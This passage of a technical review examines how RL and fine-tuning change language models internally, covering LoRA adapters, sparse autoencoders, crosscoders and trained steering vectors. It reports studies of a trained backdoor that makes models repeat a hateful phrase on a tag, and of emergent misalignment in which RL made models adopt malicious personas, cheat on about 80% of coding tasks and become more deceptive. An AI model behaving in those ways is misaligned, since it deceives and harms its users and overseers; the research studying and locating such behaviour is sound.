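| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gap there is a matter of three problems.

To find out what the 448 numbers track, the researchers collected, for each number, the 64 passages on which it was largest. They asked a language model to describe the passages' common theme in at most ten words and judge how well the description fitted. By this test, 22% of the adapter's directions, or about 99, had one clear meaning. Ordinary MLP neurons in the unadapted model scored about the same.

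Some readable directions plausibly relate to reasoning. One responds to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write before checking a step. Another responds to single-letter variables and exponents, and a third to the numbers that mark positions in a molecule. The adapter's directions respond more often than neurons do to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and the phrases people use when thinking aloud.

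These descriptions explain what makes a·x large, but not what adding b to the output does. Steering the model with the adapter's directions gave inconclusive results. The researchers needed more than 50 times the normal strength to see an effect, and at that strength the model tended to keep backtracking. The descriptions are also based only on the strongest examples, and a direction labelled "Wait" also acts, more weakly, on many tokens unrelated to waiting.

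Switching off parts of the adapter gave clearer results. Without the adapter's attention components, the model did worse but still beat the original model. Without the adapter's MLP components, it did badly on all three benchmarks and fell below the original on one. The components on the MLP's gate matrices had the largest average effect on the model's predictions. These results give a good idea of where the adapter has its effect, but they don't identify any concept it uses.

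### Why 448 numbers still needed a dictionary

The researchers then trained an SAE on the 448 numbers taken together. It had about 2,000 working features, with an average of 16 active per token. The same kind of automated judging found one clear meaning in 62% of the features and a broad but consistent meaning in another 22%. One feature responds to "Hmm" and similar signs of hesitation, another to "is" when it means "equals", and another to "closed" in its topological sense.

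A dictionary can help even with so few numbers because a meaning may lie in a combination of them. Nothing in the training pushed each number toward one meaning. Suppose two of the adapter's numbers are (1, 1) when the text expresses hesitation and (1, −1) when it contains a variable. The first number is the same in both cases, so on its own it looks polysemantic. But the sum of the two numbers is 2 for hesitation and 0 for a variable, and their difference is 0 for hesitation and 2 for a variable. If such combinations rarely occur together, the 448 numbers from different layers can represent more than 448 of them, as in any other case of superposition.

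However, the figure of 2,000 depends on choices the researchers made, so it isn't a count of what the adapter learned. They made the dictionary eight times as large as its input and chose how many features could be active. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* shows how much such choices matter. In its tests on one layer of a rank-4 adapter, the number of active features per token ranged from about 7.5 to 7,941, depending mainly on the sparsity penalty. The paper uses a penalty that gave about 31, chosen to fall within a target range of 20 to 50.

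### Reading an adapter with the base model's dictionary

A dictionary of the base model's features would be more convenient than a new one for each adapter, but it may describe the adapter's effects poorly. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* tested this on Gemma-2-9B with adapters of rank 4 to 32, trained by SFT on 10,000 examples of following instructions. It passed the difference h between the two models' activations through Gemma Scope, a published collection of SAEs for the base model. The error is

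relative error = |h − ĥ| / |h|

where ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction. Always guessing zero would score exactly 1. Gemma Scope scored between 1.13 and 2.46 in all 24 combinations of layer and rank, which is worse than guessing zero. SAEs trained specifically on the differences scored 0.34 to 0.65 on new text.

Some of this failure probably comes from the test. Gemma Scope's SAEs learned to reconstruct whole activations and can't assign a negative strength to a feature. If an adapter reduces the strength of a feature with direction d from 4 to 2, the activation changes by −2d. The SAE can't represent that change with this feature, even if it reconstructs the activations before and after perfectly.

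An SAE also adds its fixed vector b to every reconstruction, which distorts a small difference more than a large one. This fits the errors, which were largest at layer 5 (2.15 to 2.46) and only 1.13 to 1.22 at layer 38, where the differences were 15 to 18 times longer. A fairer test would encode the base and adapted activations separately and then compare the features.

Researchers can design an adapter so that its parts are easier to separate. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* trained a backdoor into models that made them repeat a hateful phrase when the prompt contained a certain tag. In the TopKLoRA adapters, only a few directions can act on each token. Switching off a selected group of these directions stopped the backdoor from working on at least 99.9% of new prompts with the tag.

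In ordinary LoRA adapters of the same rank, the corresponding groups were up to ten times larger and included at least half of the adapter. Removing such a group was no more precise than removing a random group of the same size. Both kinds of adapter had learned the same backdoor from the same examples, again through SFT, so the number of parts the backdoor involved depended on the adapter's design.

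### How much a constant vector can recover

RL can also train steering vectors directly. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze four language models and trained one vector to add to the residual stream after each layer. For Llama-3.1-8B that means 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers, or about 131,000 in all. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. These are the accuracies when training and testing used the same set of problems:

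| Model | Problems | Untrained | Steering vectors | Rank-4 LoRA | Full RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7% | 65.3% | 69.4% | 70.4% |
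| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8% | 22.1% | 24.3% | 27.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5% | 50.8% | 50.4% | 52.4% |

In these eight comparisons, the vectors recovered 80% to 116% of the gain from full RL. Where starting scores were near 1%, part of the gain may have come from learning the answer format, because an answer counted only if the model put it in a box.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, then trained a vector at one layer at a time. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, full RL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 14.3% to 43.8%. Vectors at every layer raised it to 42.9%, and the best single vector to about 40%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 11.7% to 26.4% with full RL, 25.8% with vectors at every layer, and 24.7% with the best single vector.

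All these scores come from models that sampled each token at random according to its probability. When the untrained models instead took the most likely token each time, they scored 24.8% (Qwen) and 21.5% (Llama). That change alone raised their scores by about a third of Qwen's gain from full RL and two thirds of Llama's. Much of the improvement could therefore come from making the model favour its most likely tokens more strongly, which is a simple change but hardly a concept that a person could read in the vector.

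Constant vectors work at least as well in models that generate images and video. Meral and colleagues fitted vectors that recovered at least 90% of the reward gain in the six image models described earlier, and 89.8% and 111.9% in two video models. They also trained vectors directly with RL on one image model, starting from zero. These vectors achieved 104.6% of the gain from full RL-tuned adapters for drawing requested words and 103.6% for matching people's preferences.

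Vectors fitted to SFT models did less well. Meral and colleagues used SFT to teach an image model the faces of six invented people. Fitted vectors recovered 68–83% of the gain in likeness, while a LoRA adapter of the same size recovered 81–91%. But for the RL-tuned image models, an adapter of the same size had no detectable advantage over vectors.

A likely reason is that a constant vector can make better use of what the frozen model can already draw, but can't supply all the details of a face that wasn't in its training data. But this comparison changes both the task and the training method. To separate their effects, researchers would need to test RL on a task that requires new knowledge, or SFT on one that doesn't.

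### What the trained vectors do

A vector at the last layer is the easiest to interpret because only one step remains before the model outputs a token. In that step, the model compares the activation with an output direction for each token, and the closest matches get the highest probabilities. Sinii and colleagues found that Qwen's last-layer vector was most similar to the direction for "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The vector's main effect was to make "To" more likely as the first word of an answer, as in "To solve this problem".

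They then left the model untrained and added "To" to the end of each prompt. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. The vector had closed just over half the gap between the untrained model and full RL, so one opening word accounts for a surprisingly large part of the improvement. In Llama, the vector helped much less, and the favoured word was "Step". When the model always chose the most likely token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector, probably because the vector also disturbs the rest of the answer.

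This is the clearest case of a trained vector with a readable effect, but the vector only partly matches the direction for "To". Their cosine similarity is 0.37, so just 14% of the vector's squared length lies along that direction. The vector's other close matches include "So", "For" and several kinds of bracket.

In Qwen, the vector one layer earlier also favours "To" at the beginning of an answer, but later it promotes words such as "calculations" over "solution", along with new lines and the marks that begin Python comments. Sinii and colleagues traced how it works by adding it at different points inside the final layer. Skipping the attention step preserved more than half of the gain, and adding the vector only to the values of a single attention head restored the rest.

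Adding a vector to a head's values doesn't change which tokens the head attends to. The head averages the values with weights that add up to 1, so adding the same vector to every value adds a fixed vector to the average, whatever the text. This has the same effect as adding a constant just before the MLP, and a vector trained at that point did at least as well. In Llama, skipping attention kept about 70% of the gain, but no single head accounted for the rest.

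Vectors in earlier layers are harder to interpret. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* compared each vector with the output directions, as one would at the last layer, and used a language model to sort the 50 closest tokens into topics. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on GSM8K, the vector at layer 30 matched "because", "therefore" and "however", and the one at layer 17 matched "correctness", "precision" and "confirmation". The vector at layer 2 matched programming terms and proper names, including "ComponentFixture", "Pelosi" and "Switzerland".

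The paper suggests that code resembles mathematical notation and that word problems contain names. Those explanations are possible, but they were proposed after the results were known, and they give the vector two unrelated meanings. The method also ignores what later layers do to the vector, which the paper acknowledges can make the readings misleading. A vector at layer 2 still has nearly the whole model to pass through. A good check would be to put random vectors through the same procedure, because a language model asked to find topics in 50 words will usually find some.

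Researchers understand the most effective vectors less well than some weaker ones. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Qwen's best vectors, from about layers 14 to 16, scored 39–40%, while the better-understood vectors from the last layer and the one before it scored 29.4% and 36.9%. The paper leaves the exact mechanism of the middle-layer vectors to future work.

### Different vectors with similar effects

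Sinii and colleagues measured how a vector added at an early layer had changed the activations by the time they reached a later layer. The change was usually close to perpendicular to the vector that RL had learned at that later layer, which suggests that the early vector was not simply carrying forward the same reasoning feature. By the end of the model, the average changes caused by the vectors at every layer but the last had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with one another, while the last layer's vector remained clearly different, at around 0.21. RL had thus learned different directions at different depths that led to much the same change in the output.

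At a given layer, the vector's direction affects performance. When additional vectors were trained at layers 14 and 15, each perpendicular to the ones before it, performance fell with every new vector. This suggests that the original direction was not arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the vector has a single meaning.

Meral and colleagues found two sets of vectors for drawing words that worked about equally well but had a cosine similarity of only 0.33. One fit started at zero and the other at the average difference between the RL-tuned model's activations and the base model's. The second set stayed very close to its starting point (cosine similarity 0.97), but the small change that fitting added was very similar to the whole first set (0.90). The two sets therefore seem to share the part that helps with drawing words, and most of the second set's length seems to contribute little.

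The main set of fitted vectors gave more evidence of this. The average difference by itself recovered only 21.5% of the gain in drawing words, while the part of the fitted vectors perpendicular to it kept 96%. The eight directions in which the base model's activations vary most held 64% of the squared length of the vectors added to text tokens, yet removing these directions from the vectors everywhere did not reduce the gain. Someone who named the vectors after their largest components would therefore have described a part that was not needed for the gain.

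Vectors can also carry over to related models. Sinii and colleagues added one model's vectors to another and compared the improvement with what the second model got from its own vectors. Vectors from Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its instruction-tuned version 94% of that improvement, while transfer in the other direction gave 38%. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave 74% when added to the general 7B base model, but slightly harmed the instruction-tuned one.

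For Llama, transferring vectors from the base model to the instruction-tuned model gave 74% when both used the same prompt format. With the format from the main experiments, the transferred vectors did not help (11.7%, against 11.8% without vectors), although the instruction-tuned model's own vectors raised the score to 26.1%. Related models evidently share some useful directions. The Llama results also suggest that a vector can depend heavily on how the prompt is written, which would be odd if it simply represented careful reasoning.

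### Whether full RL works the same way

Sinii and colleagues conclude that RL mostly strengthens reasoning skills that the pretrained model already has. Their view is supported by the fact that the frozen weights must do all the problem-specific computation, as in the image models. They also assume that a steering vector can only amplify existing features. The experiment doesn't test that assumption, and a vector could also push later layers into combinations of features that the base model rarely used. They trained the vectors and the full models separately, so similar scores don't establish that both kinds of training changed the same things inside the model.

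Meral and colleagues made a more direct comparison, although only in image models. In the experiment described earlier, the RL-tuned word-drawing model kept only 26.4% of its gain when its image tokens used the base model's text keys and values. It kept 95.2% when those keys and values came from the base model with the word-drawing vectors added, and 44.0% when the added vectors had been fitted for a different reward, human preference. So the fitted vectors seem to reproduce much of RL's effect through the text keys and values, and to do so specifically for the task.

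The fitted vectors also reproduced RL's side effects. RL for human preferences reduced the variation in colour to 55% of the base model's level and the variety of images for a single prompt to 52%. With the fitted vectors, the figures were 54% and 52%. This is strong evidence that the vectors capture more than the reward. Because the "preference" vectors also reduced colour and variety, even their overall effect is hard to sum up as one concept.

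Other measurements show that much of what RL changed in these models varied with the input, even though a well-chosen constant vector could achieve most of the same reward. Reducing the RL-tuned adapters to the strongest rank-one piece in each matrix kept only 43% of the gain for preferences and 63% for drawing words. Meral and colleagues also replaced the adapters' changes, which differed from token to token, with their averages. This closed 63% of the gap between the base model's predictions and those of the preference model, but only 31% for the word-drawing model.

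Meral and colleagues do not claim that an RL-tuned model needs these vectors to achieve its gain, or that its weight update is low-rank. They leave open whether new input-dependent changes would improve the rewards, or whether current RL methods cannot learn such changes.

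## What changes in the features when a model is trained with RL

Steering vectors can match much of RL's gain, but they don't show what RL changed inside a language model. To study those changes, researchers compare the model's features before and after RL, then test whether the features that changed produce the new behaviour. Some of these studies report that very few features matter, with 50 in one model, 16 in another and one in a third.

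### Few features belong to the RL-tuned model alone

The most direct comparison of RL with SFT is in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. For RL they used GRPO and rewarded only the right final answer. For SFT they used worked solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. They then trained a crosscoder on the middle layers of each tuned model and its base model, and calculated for every feature

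specificity = length in tuned model / (length in base model + length in tuned model)

where the lengths are those of the feature's two decoder directions. A feature that both models share equally scores 0.5, and one that only the tuned model has scores 1.

Most features scored close to 0.5 after either kind of training. But many features scored above 0.8 after SFT, some near 1, while very few scored near either end of the scale after RL. The same contrast appeared in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

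RL may not be the only reason that fewer new features appeared. The SFT runs used a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵, 50 times the rate in the RL runs. Higher rates change more stored weights and could also create more new features, so a comparison at matched rates would help separate the effect of RL from that of the learning rate.

Even if a crosscoder finds few model-specific features, RL may have changed how often the model uses many of the shared ones. Suppose RL makes a model check its work twice as often. Given the same passage of checking, the models before and after RL may have nearly the same activations, so the crosscoder would treat "checking" as a shared feature even though RL had doubled its use.

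### Do the changed features keep changing?

To follow the features through training, the same researchers saved five checkpoints of each run, trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and listed the 50 features most specific to the tuned model. In the SFT runs, many of the same features stayed on the list from early on, but in the RL runs, successive lists had almost nothing in common until near the end. The researchers conclude that RL keeps revising which features matter.

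The paper gives a reason to doubt this. Features from separately trained crosscoders aren't directly comparable, because each crosscoder may learn a different set of directions. The large overlap in the SFT runs suggests that some features can be matched. But RL produced few features that stood out, so its top 50 must include many with nearly equal scores, and small differences between crosscoders could change their ranking.

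*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* avoids this problem by training a single SAE on activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and all its RL checkpoints together, so each feature keeps the same direction throughout. The features changed smoothly, without constant turnover, and about 86% of their total strengthening happened in the first 50 of 600 steps. The model and layer differed from those in the crosscoder work, so this doesn't refute the crosscoder result, but it suggests that some of the turnover came from the method.

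The number of changed features in this run depends heavily on what counts as a change. About ten features, mentioned earlier, changed substantially in average strength. But by the end of training, only 71.6% of the features active in either the base or the RL-tuned model were active in both, so well over ten had changed in some way. RL may also have changed parts of the activations that the SAE didn't capture, since it left slightly more than half of their variance unexplained.

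Different training runs change partly different features. When the researchers repeated the experiment with four RL algorithms, the changes across all features had an average correlation of 0.42 between algorithms. GRPO and a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, were fairly similar in which features they weakened, but much less similar in which they strengthened.

How features change also depends on the difficulty of the training problems. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, training on problems of medium difficulty strengthened the largest number of reasoning features and weakened relatively few, while training on hard problems weakened the most. The paper tracks 13 features that started near zero and rose steadily over 29 checkpoints. It interprets them as new kinds of reasoning, such as breaking a problem into parts, but they could also be old features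 that the base model rarely used on these problems.

### The 50 features and the 16 features

To find features that affect behaviour, the researchers behind *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* turned to five multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics. From each one they took only the questions that the base model had got wrong and the RL-tuned model had got right. They compared the two models' activations at the final token of each question and gave every feature a score:

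score = average of (strength in the RL-tuned model − strength in the base model)

For each benchmark, they kept the features that scored more than 20% of the top feature's score. If the top feature rose by 2.0 on average, others had to rise by more than 0.4. They then kept only the features that passed on all five benchmarks, which left 50 in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B.

These numbers depend on the selection rule. A threshold of 10% would probably have kept more features. The rule also excludes every feature that RL weakened and any that helped with only some of the subjects. So the small sets show that some features rose on all five benchmarks, but RL may have changed more features than the 50 or 16 selected.

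The researchers then set these features to zero in the RL-tuned models. In a second test, they fixed them at a high value in the base models. This table gives the percentage of the selected questions on which the RL-tuned model lost its right answer, and the percentage on which the base model gained one:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B: lost | Qwen3-4B: gained | Qwen2.5-7B: lost | Qwen2.5-7B: gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
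| OpenBookQA | 46.2% | 36.3% | 21.9% | 12.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 43.9% | 36.0% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| HeadQA | 21.2% | 21.2% | 23.8% | 14.3% |
| SciQ | 14.0% | 38.0% | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 33.3% | 33.3% | 20.0% | 40.0% |
| LogiQA | 24.5% | 23.3% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| PIQA | 17.6% | 28.2% | 11.8% | 32.9% |

LogiQA and PIQA were not used to choose the features, so the effects on them are good evidence that the features matter beyond the original five benchmarks.

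The researchers selected questions that the RL-tuned model answered correctly and the base model did not, so the models start at 100% and 0%. The share explained, as defined at the start, is therefore the percentage of correct answers lost when the features are set to zero. It ranges from 12% to 46%, so these features account for less than half of the difference between the models, even on questions chosen to show it. These figures may overestimate the share, because setting a feature to zero removes what the base model already used as well as what RL added.

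The gains in the base models are harder to interpret because a model can correct a wrong answer by switching to another option at random. This works a third of the time with four options, a quarter of the time with five (as in CommonsenseQA), and every time with two (as in PIQA). Nine of the 14 gains are no higher than random switching would give if the model changed every answer. The intervention probably changed fewer, so the features may well have done better than chance, but the paper doesn't report how many answers changed.

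A control that amplified 50 random features would help show whether the gains depend on which features are chosen. Neither the main text nor the appendix reports such a control or the number of questions in each test.

The paper also doesn't report how the interventions affect scores on whole benchmarks. On CommonsenseQA, RL lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 77.6% to 76.1%, so the base model must have correctly answered more questions that the RL-tuned model got wrong than the reverse. Tests on only the questions that RL corrected can't show whether the 16 features improve the model's answers overall, since amplifying them might spoil as many answers as it corrects.

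For Qwen3-4B, RL raised the CommonsenseQA score from 20.1% to 50.5%. But 20.1% is about what guessing among five options would give, and a 4-billion-parameter model probably has more common sense than that. Some of the gain may have come from learning how to answer a multiple-choice question. The paper doesn't describe what the 50 or 16 features respond to, so it doesn't show that they are readable, and we can't tell whether they represent something like careful reasoning or something like "choose an option now".

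### One feature for calling tools

Shportko and colleagues make the strongest claim for a single feature. They studied Qwen2.5-3B before and after RL trained it to call tools, which means writing structured requests that another program can carry out. They trained 48 crosscoders on both models. Twelve were ordinary, and the other 36 were partitioned, with some features reserved for the RL-tuned model, an equal number for the base model, and the rest shared.

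They then steered the RL-tuned model at layer 13. With one reserved feature amplified to 32 times its normal strength, tool correctness rose by 65 percentage points. These are the best results for different numbers of features:

| Features steered | Reserved features, partitioned crosscoder | Ordinary crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +65.0 | +47.5 |
| 2 | +65.0 | +57.5 |
| 3 | +62.5 | +30.0 |
| 5 | +47.5 | +57.5 |
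| 33 | not tested | +70.0 |

Shportko and colleagues emphasise that the partitioned crosscoder reaches its maximum with one feature, while the ordinary crosscoder needs 33. Each result comes from only 40 prompts, so a gain of 65 points is 26 prompts, 47.5 points is 19, and 70 points is 28. The 95% confidence interval is 48 to 82 points for the 65-point gain and 27 to 68 points for a single feature of the ordinary crosscoder.

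Each figure is also the best result from several steering strengths tried on the same prompts, which tends to exaggerate the gain. The researchers acknowledge they have not repeated the best results on new prompts. A single feature has a large effect with either kind of crosscoder, but the data provide little evidence about whether one kind needs more features than the other.

The partition itself creates some of the concentration. The features reserved for the RL-tuned model formed a clearly separate group whose directions differed from those of the other features. In an ordinary crosscoder of the same size, the features most specific to the RL-tuned model were scattered among the rest, so the researchers conclude that the partition caused the separation.

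The partition also didn't capture everything the model learned from RL. Steering 38 shared features raised tool correctness by 62.5 points, almost as much as steering the single reserved feature did. When the researchers penalised activity in the reserved features during training, some of the information about tools seemed to move into the shared ones. They describe the partition as a filter that collects the most model-specific features but doesn't contain the whole ability.

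### A score that rises without steering

One of their results makes the 65-point gain look less impressive. Before any steering, the researchers replaced the RL-tuned model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions. Average tool correctness rose from 19% to 50.1%, and it rose with all 48 crosscoders, even though reconstructions lose some information and would be expected to make the model worse. The same replacement raised the base model's score from 0% to 6.8%, although the base model never produced a tool call in the required format.

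Shportko and colleagues suggest that the crosscoder removes noise and keeps what matters for tool use. Another possibility is that its reconstructions are biased toward tool use, since half of its training examples came from the tool-use dataset. The test also stopped each answer after 200 tokens, so anything that made the model start its tool call sooner could have raised the score. Whatever the reason, the score is fairly easy to raise, since it more than doubled without anyone targeting a feature.

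The score is also limited because it counts a call as correct if the tool's name roughly matches one listed in the prompt, whether or not that tool suits the request. In one example, the prompt listed seven functions for handling lists and text. The unsteered model replied that the request was unclear and asked for more details, which earned no credit. The steered model made up a user who wanted to split a list into chunks of two and then called the function for splitting lists, which counted as correct.

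That example fits the researchers' description of the reserved features as detectors of structural templates. These features respond to narrow formatting markers, such as the one that opens a tool call. The steered feature can therefore be interpreted, but it seems to represent the form of a tool call more than a judgement that a tool would be useful.

Shportko and colleagues steered only the RL-tuned model and don't report switching the feature off, so their experiment shows that one feature can trigger more tool calls, but not how much of RL's improvement depends on it. In discussing future work, they cautiously suggest that steering could offer control over a running model if behaviours learned through RL "reliably condense into small feature sets".

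### Formatting and reasoning

Formatting also dominates the features in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* The features that RL strengthened respond to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the edges of mathematical notation and the start of a new step. Those it weakened respond to the objects and units in a problem, and to connecting text. The researchers added the strengthened features' directions to the base model near its last layer, and graded the answers in three ways:

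| Measure | Base model | Base model, steered | RL-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer in the required format | 5.0% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| Right answer in any format | 27.5% | 33.3% | 30.8% |
| Required format, right or wrong | 9.2% | 60.0% | 53.3% |

Steering reproduced the whole gain from RL, but steering along random directions did not. Judging by the confidence intervals, the test had 120 problems, so the steered model's lead over the RL-tuned one is two problems. Of all the results for RL on a language model, this comes closest to showing a feature-sparse behaviour that people can also interpret. But the behaviour is mainly putting answers where the grader checks for them. In this comparison, RL raised the number of correct answers, counted in any format, by only four.

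Training for another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate improved the answers themselves, raising accuracy in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%. The formatting features changed early, while the features related to reasoning changed later and more slowly. A study of a short run could therefore find a few formatting features and miss most of what the model would learn in a longer run.

The researchers also looked for features responsible for the arithmetic. They selected a small set using four criteria, including whether the features were active when the base model found a rare correct answer and whether they distinguished hard problems from trivial ones. Switching off this set in the RL-tuned model cut accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500. Switching off a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than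 one percentage point, and switching off random sets of the same size had almost no effect.

These controls make the result much more convincing. The arithmetic features evidently matter specifically for arithmetic, since switching them off hardly affected performance on general-knowledge questions.

But the reverse experiment mostly failed. Holding the features at a high level in the base model added only 6 points, compared with about 34 from RL. The features stay active throughout an answer in the RL-tuned model, whereas they fade in the base model. The researchers conclude that the features belong to a process that the model has to sustain, and that holding them at a fixed level can't replace it.

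A simpler explanation is that any model needs these features to do arithmetic. If so, removing them would also hurt the base model, and the drop in performance would be weak evidence of what RL added. Switching off the same features in the base model would test this. The paper's ablations in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were inconclusive, so the evidence so far comes from one small model.

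Labels like "reasoning feature" also need checking. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took features that were more active on reasoning than on other text, and inserted a few words associated with those features into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45–90% of the features became active. Many may therefore track words that often accompany reasoning.

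### What the persona features show about RL

RL can also teach unwanted behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) seems to trace one such behaviour, emergent misalignment, to a handful of features. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. For example, a model trained to give incorrect advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

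RL produced this effect, as SFT did. A grader rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for writing insecure code or giving bad advice on health, legal matters or car maintenance. A version of o3-mini without safety training received the same RL training. Both became more misaligned, and the version without safety training changed considerably more. In their reasoning before answering, the models sometimes described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona or being "AntiGPT".

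The feature measurements come from a different model, GPT-4o, and a different kind of training, SFT. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o, then compared the model's features before and after SFT on bad advice. They took the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most and steered with each one. The ten most effective included several related to sarcasm and one for a "toxic persona". Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

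These are strong results about SFT. For RL, the evidence is what the o3-mini models wrote about their personas, which is suggestive but doesn't measure any feature. In an experiment on cheating, RL taught a model in the o3-mini family to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks, and the model also became more deceptive in some other situations. But the researchers measured the toxic persona feature only in GPT-4o, after SFT on 6,000 examples of cheating.

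No single feature's effects matched the pattern of bad behaviour in any of the misaligned models, even those trained with SFT. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors.

A follow-up paper, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), extends the steering result to four open-weight models. Steering a single feature raised misalignment to as much as 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. These misaligned models, too, had become misaligned through fine-tuning on misaligned data.

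Wang and colleagues make one argument that depends on RL. A reward carries far less information than example text, so they infer that general misalignment must be "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. That inference is reasonable. But as with the 13-number adapter, a short specification doesn't limit how many features the behaviour uses.

### Signs of wider change

Other measurements suggest that RL can make a model's internal activity less concentrated. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) used gradients to estimate how much a model's predictions would suffer without each connection between its attention and MLP blocks. After RL with GRPO or a related algorithm, PPO, the connections were generally more important on average, and the importance was spread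 more evenly among them. A model trained with DPO didn't show these changes consistently.

They measured concentration by kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme values dominate. One of their models was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, apparently the same one in which Mukherjee and colleagues found 68.5% of the weights unchanged. On the MATH problems, RL lowered this model's kurtosis from between 303 and 393 to between 189 and 253, depending on how much of each answer was included. So in this model, RL left most of the weights unchanged but spread importance over more connections.

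A single connection between whole blocks can carry thousands of features. The researchers also used only questions that both models answered correctly, whereas the tests of the 50 and 16 features used only questions that the model answered correctly only after RL. RL could spread out the processing of problems the model could already solve while relying on a few features for newly solved ones. Applying both methods to both sets of questions would test this.

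The base model may affect how widely the changes spread. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) tracked which attention heads became important during GRPO. In Qwen2.5-Math, these heads were concentrated at a few positions, but in Llama-3.2 many more became active across the early and middle layers. The paper suggests that Llama started with weaker mathematical skills and so had more to learn. This fits Morris and colleagues' finding that Llama models needed larger adapters than Qwen models, although neither result tests the explanation directly.

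The features that change most may not be the ones that determine the answer. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play Tic-Tac-Toe with GRPO. RL changed which features were most prominent in the middle layers, without adding or removing information about the game's concepts. But swapping activations between runs showed that the next move was determined in the late layers. The game is simple enough to analyse completely, which makes the finding clear but limits how far it applies.

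### Measuring weights and behaviour in the same model

None of these studies infers its features from the sparsity of a weight update. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) comes closest to measuring both the features and the sparsity. It compares the weights of two models trained with RL on programming tasks, which differed in how they traded off correct code against efficient code. The weight differences were almost equally large in nearly all 64 layers. They were also high-dimensional, with the ten strongest directions in each layer accounting for only 10–19% of the squared change.

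The effect on behaviour was much less even. When the researchers combined layers from the two models, the first 16 and last 16 layers had almost no effect, and the middle 32 accounted for the whole difference in behaviour. Layers 24 to 31 accounted for about half of it, although they contained only about an eighth of the total squared weight change.

In this case, measuring the weights would not have shown where the behaviour was. The experiment narrows the behaviour down to a group of layers, but it could still depend on a few features in those layers or many thousands. The tool-calling model would suit the missing comparison, because both versions are public and their crosscoders already exist. Researchers could count the changed weights and then measure how much of the tool use the reserved features explain.

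## What it takes to show that few features carry a behaviour

Applying the same rule to the same two models always gives the same count of changed weights, but the count of features can vary because it depends on which trained dictionary is used. In the tool-calling experiment, for instance, the best result took one feature with one kind of crosscoder and 33 with another. Anyone who claims that few features carry a behaviour therefore has to show that the small number isn't an artefact of the dictionary, and also that those features cause the behaviour.

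### Features that only look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that the usual L1 penalty for training crosscoders can make a feature look specific to the fine-tuned model when the base model also has it. The penalty grows with the length of each direction, so training can shrink the feature's direction for the base model to zero.

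Suppose a feature has a strength of 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model, the penalty is 0.3 per unit of length, and errors are squared. Keeping a base direction of length 0.1 adds 0.03 to the loss, while deleting it leaves an error of 0.1, which adds only 0.01. The crosscoder therefore deletes the direction, and a feature that was already in the base model looks new.

The L1 penalty also allows a shared feature to split in two. If a shared feature has two directions of length 1, its penalty is twice its activity. A base-only feature and a fine-tuned-only feature pointing the same way have the same total penalty, so the penalty does not push training towards the single shared feature.

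Minder and colleagues compared L1 with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch of text. BatchTopK does not directly penalise short directions, and a split feature takes up two of the available places instead of one. To check each supposedly new feature, they measured how strongly its direction was present in each model's activations. They called the feature false if its direction was more than 0.6 times as strong in the base model as in the fine-tuned one.

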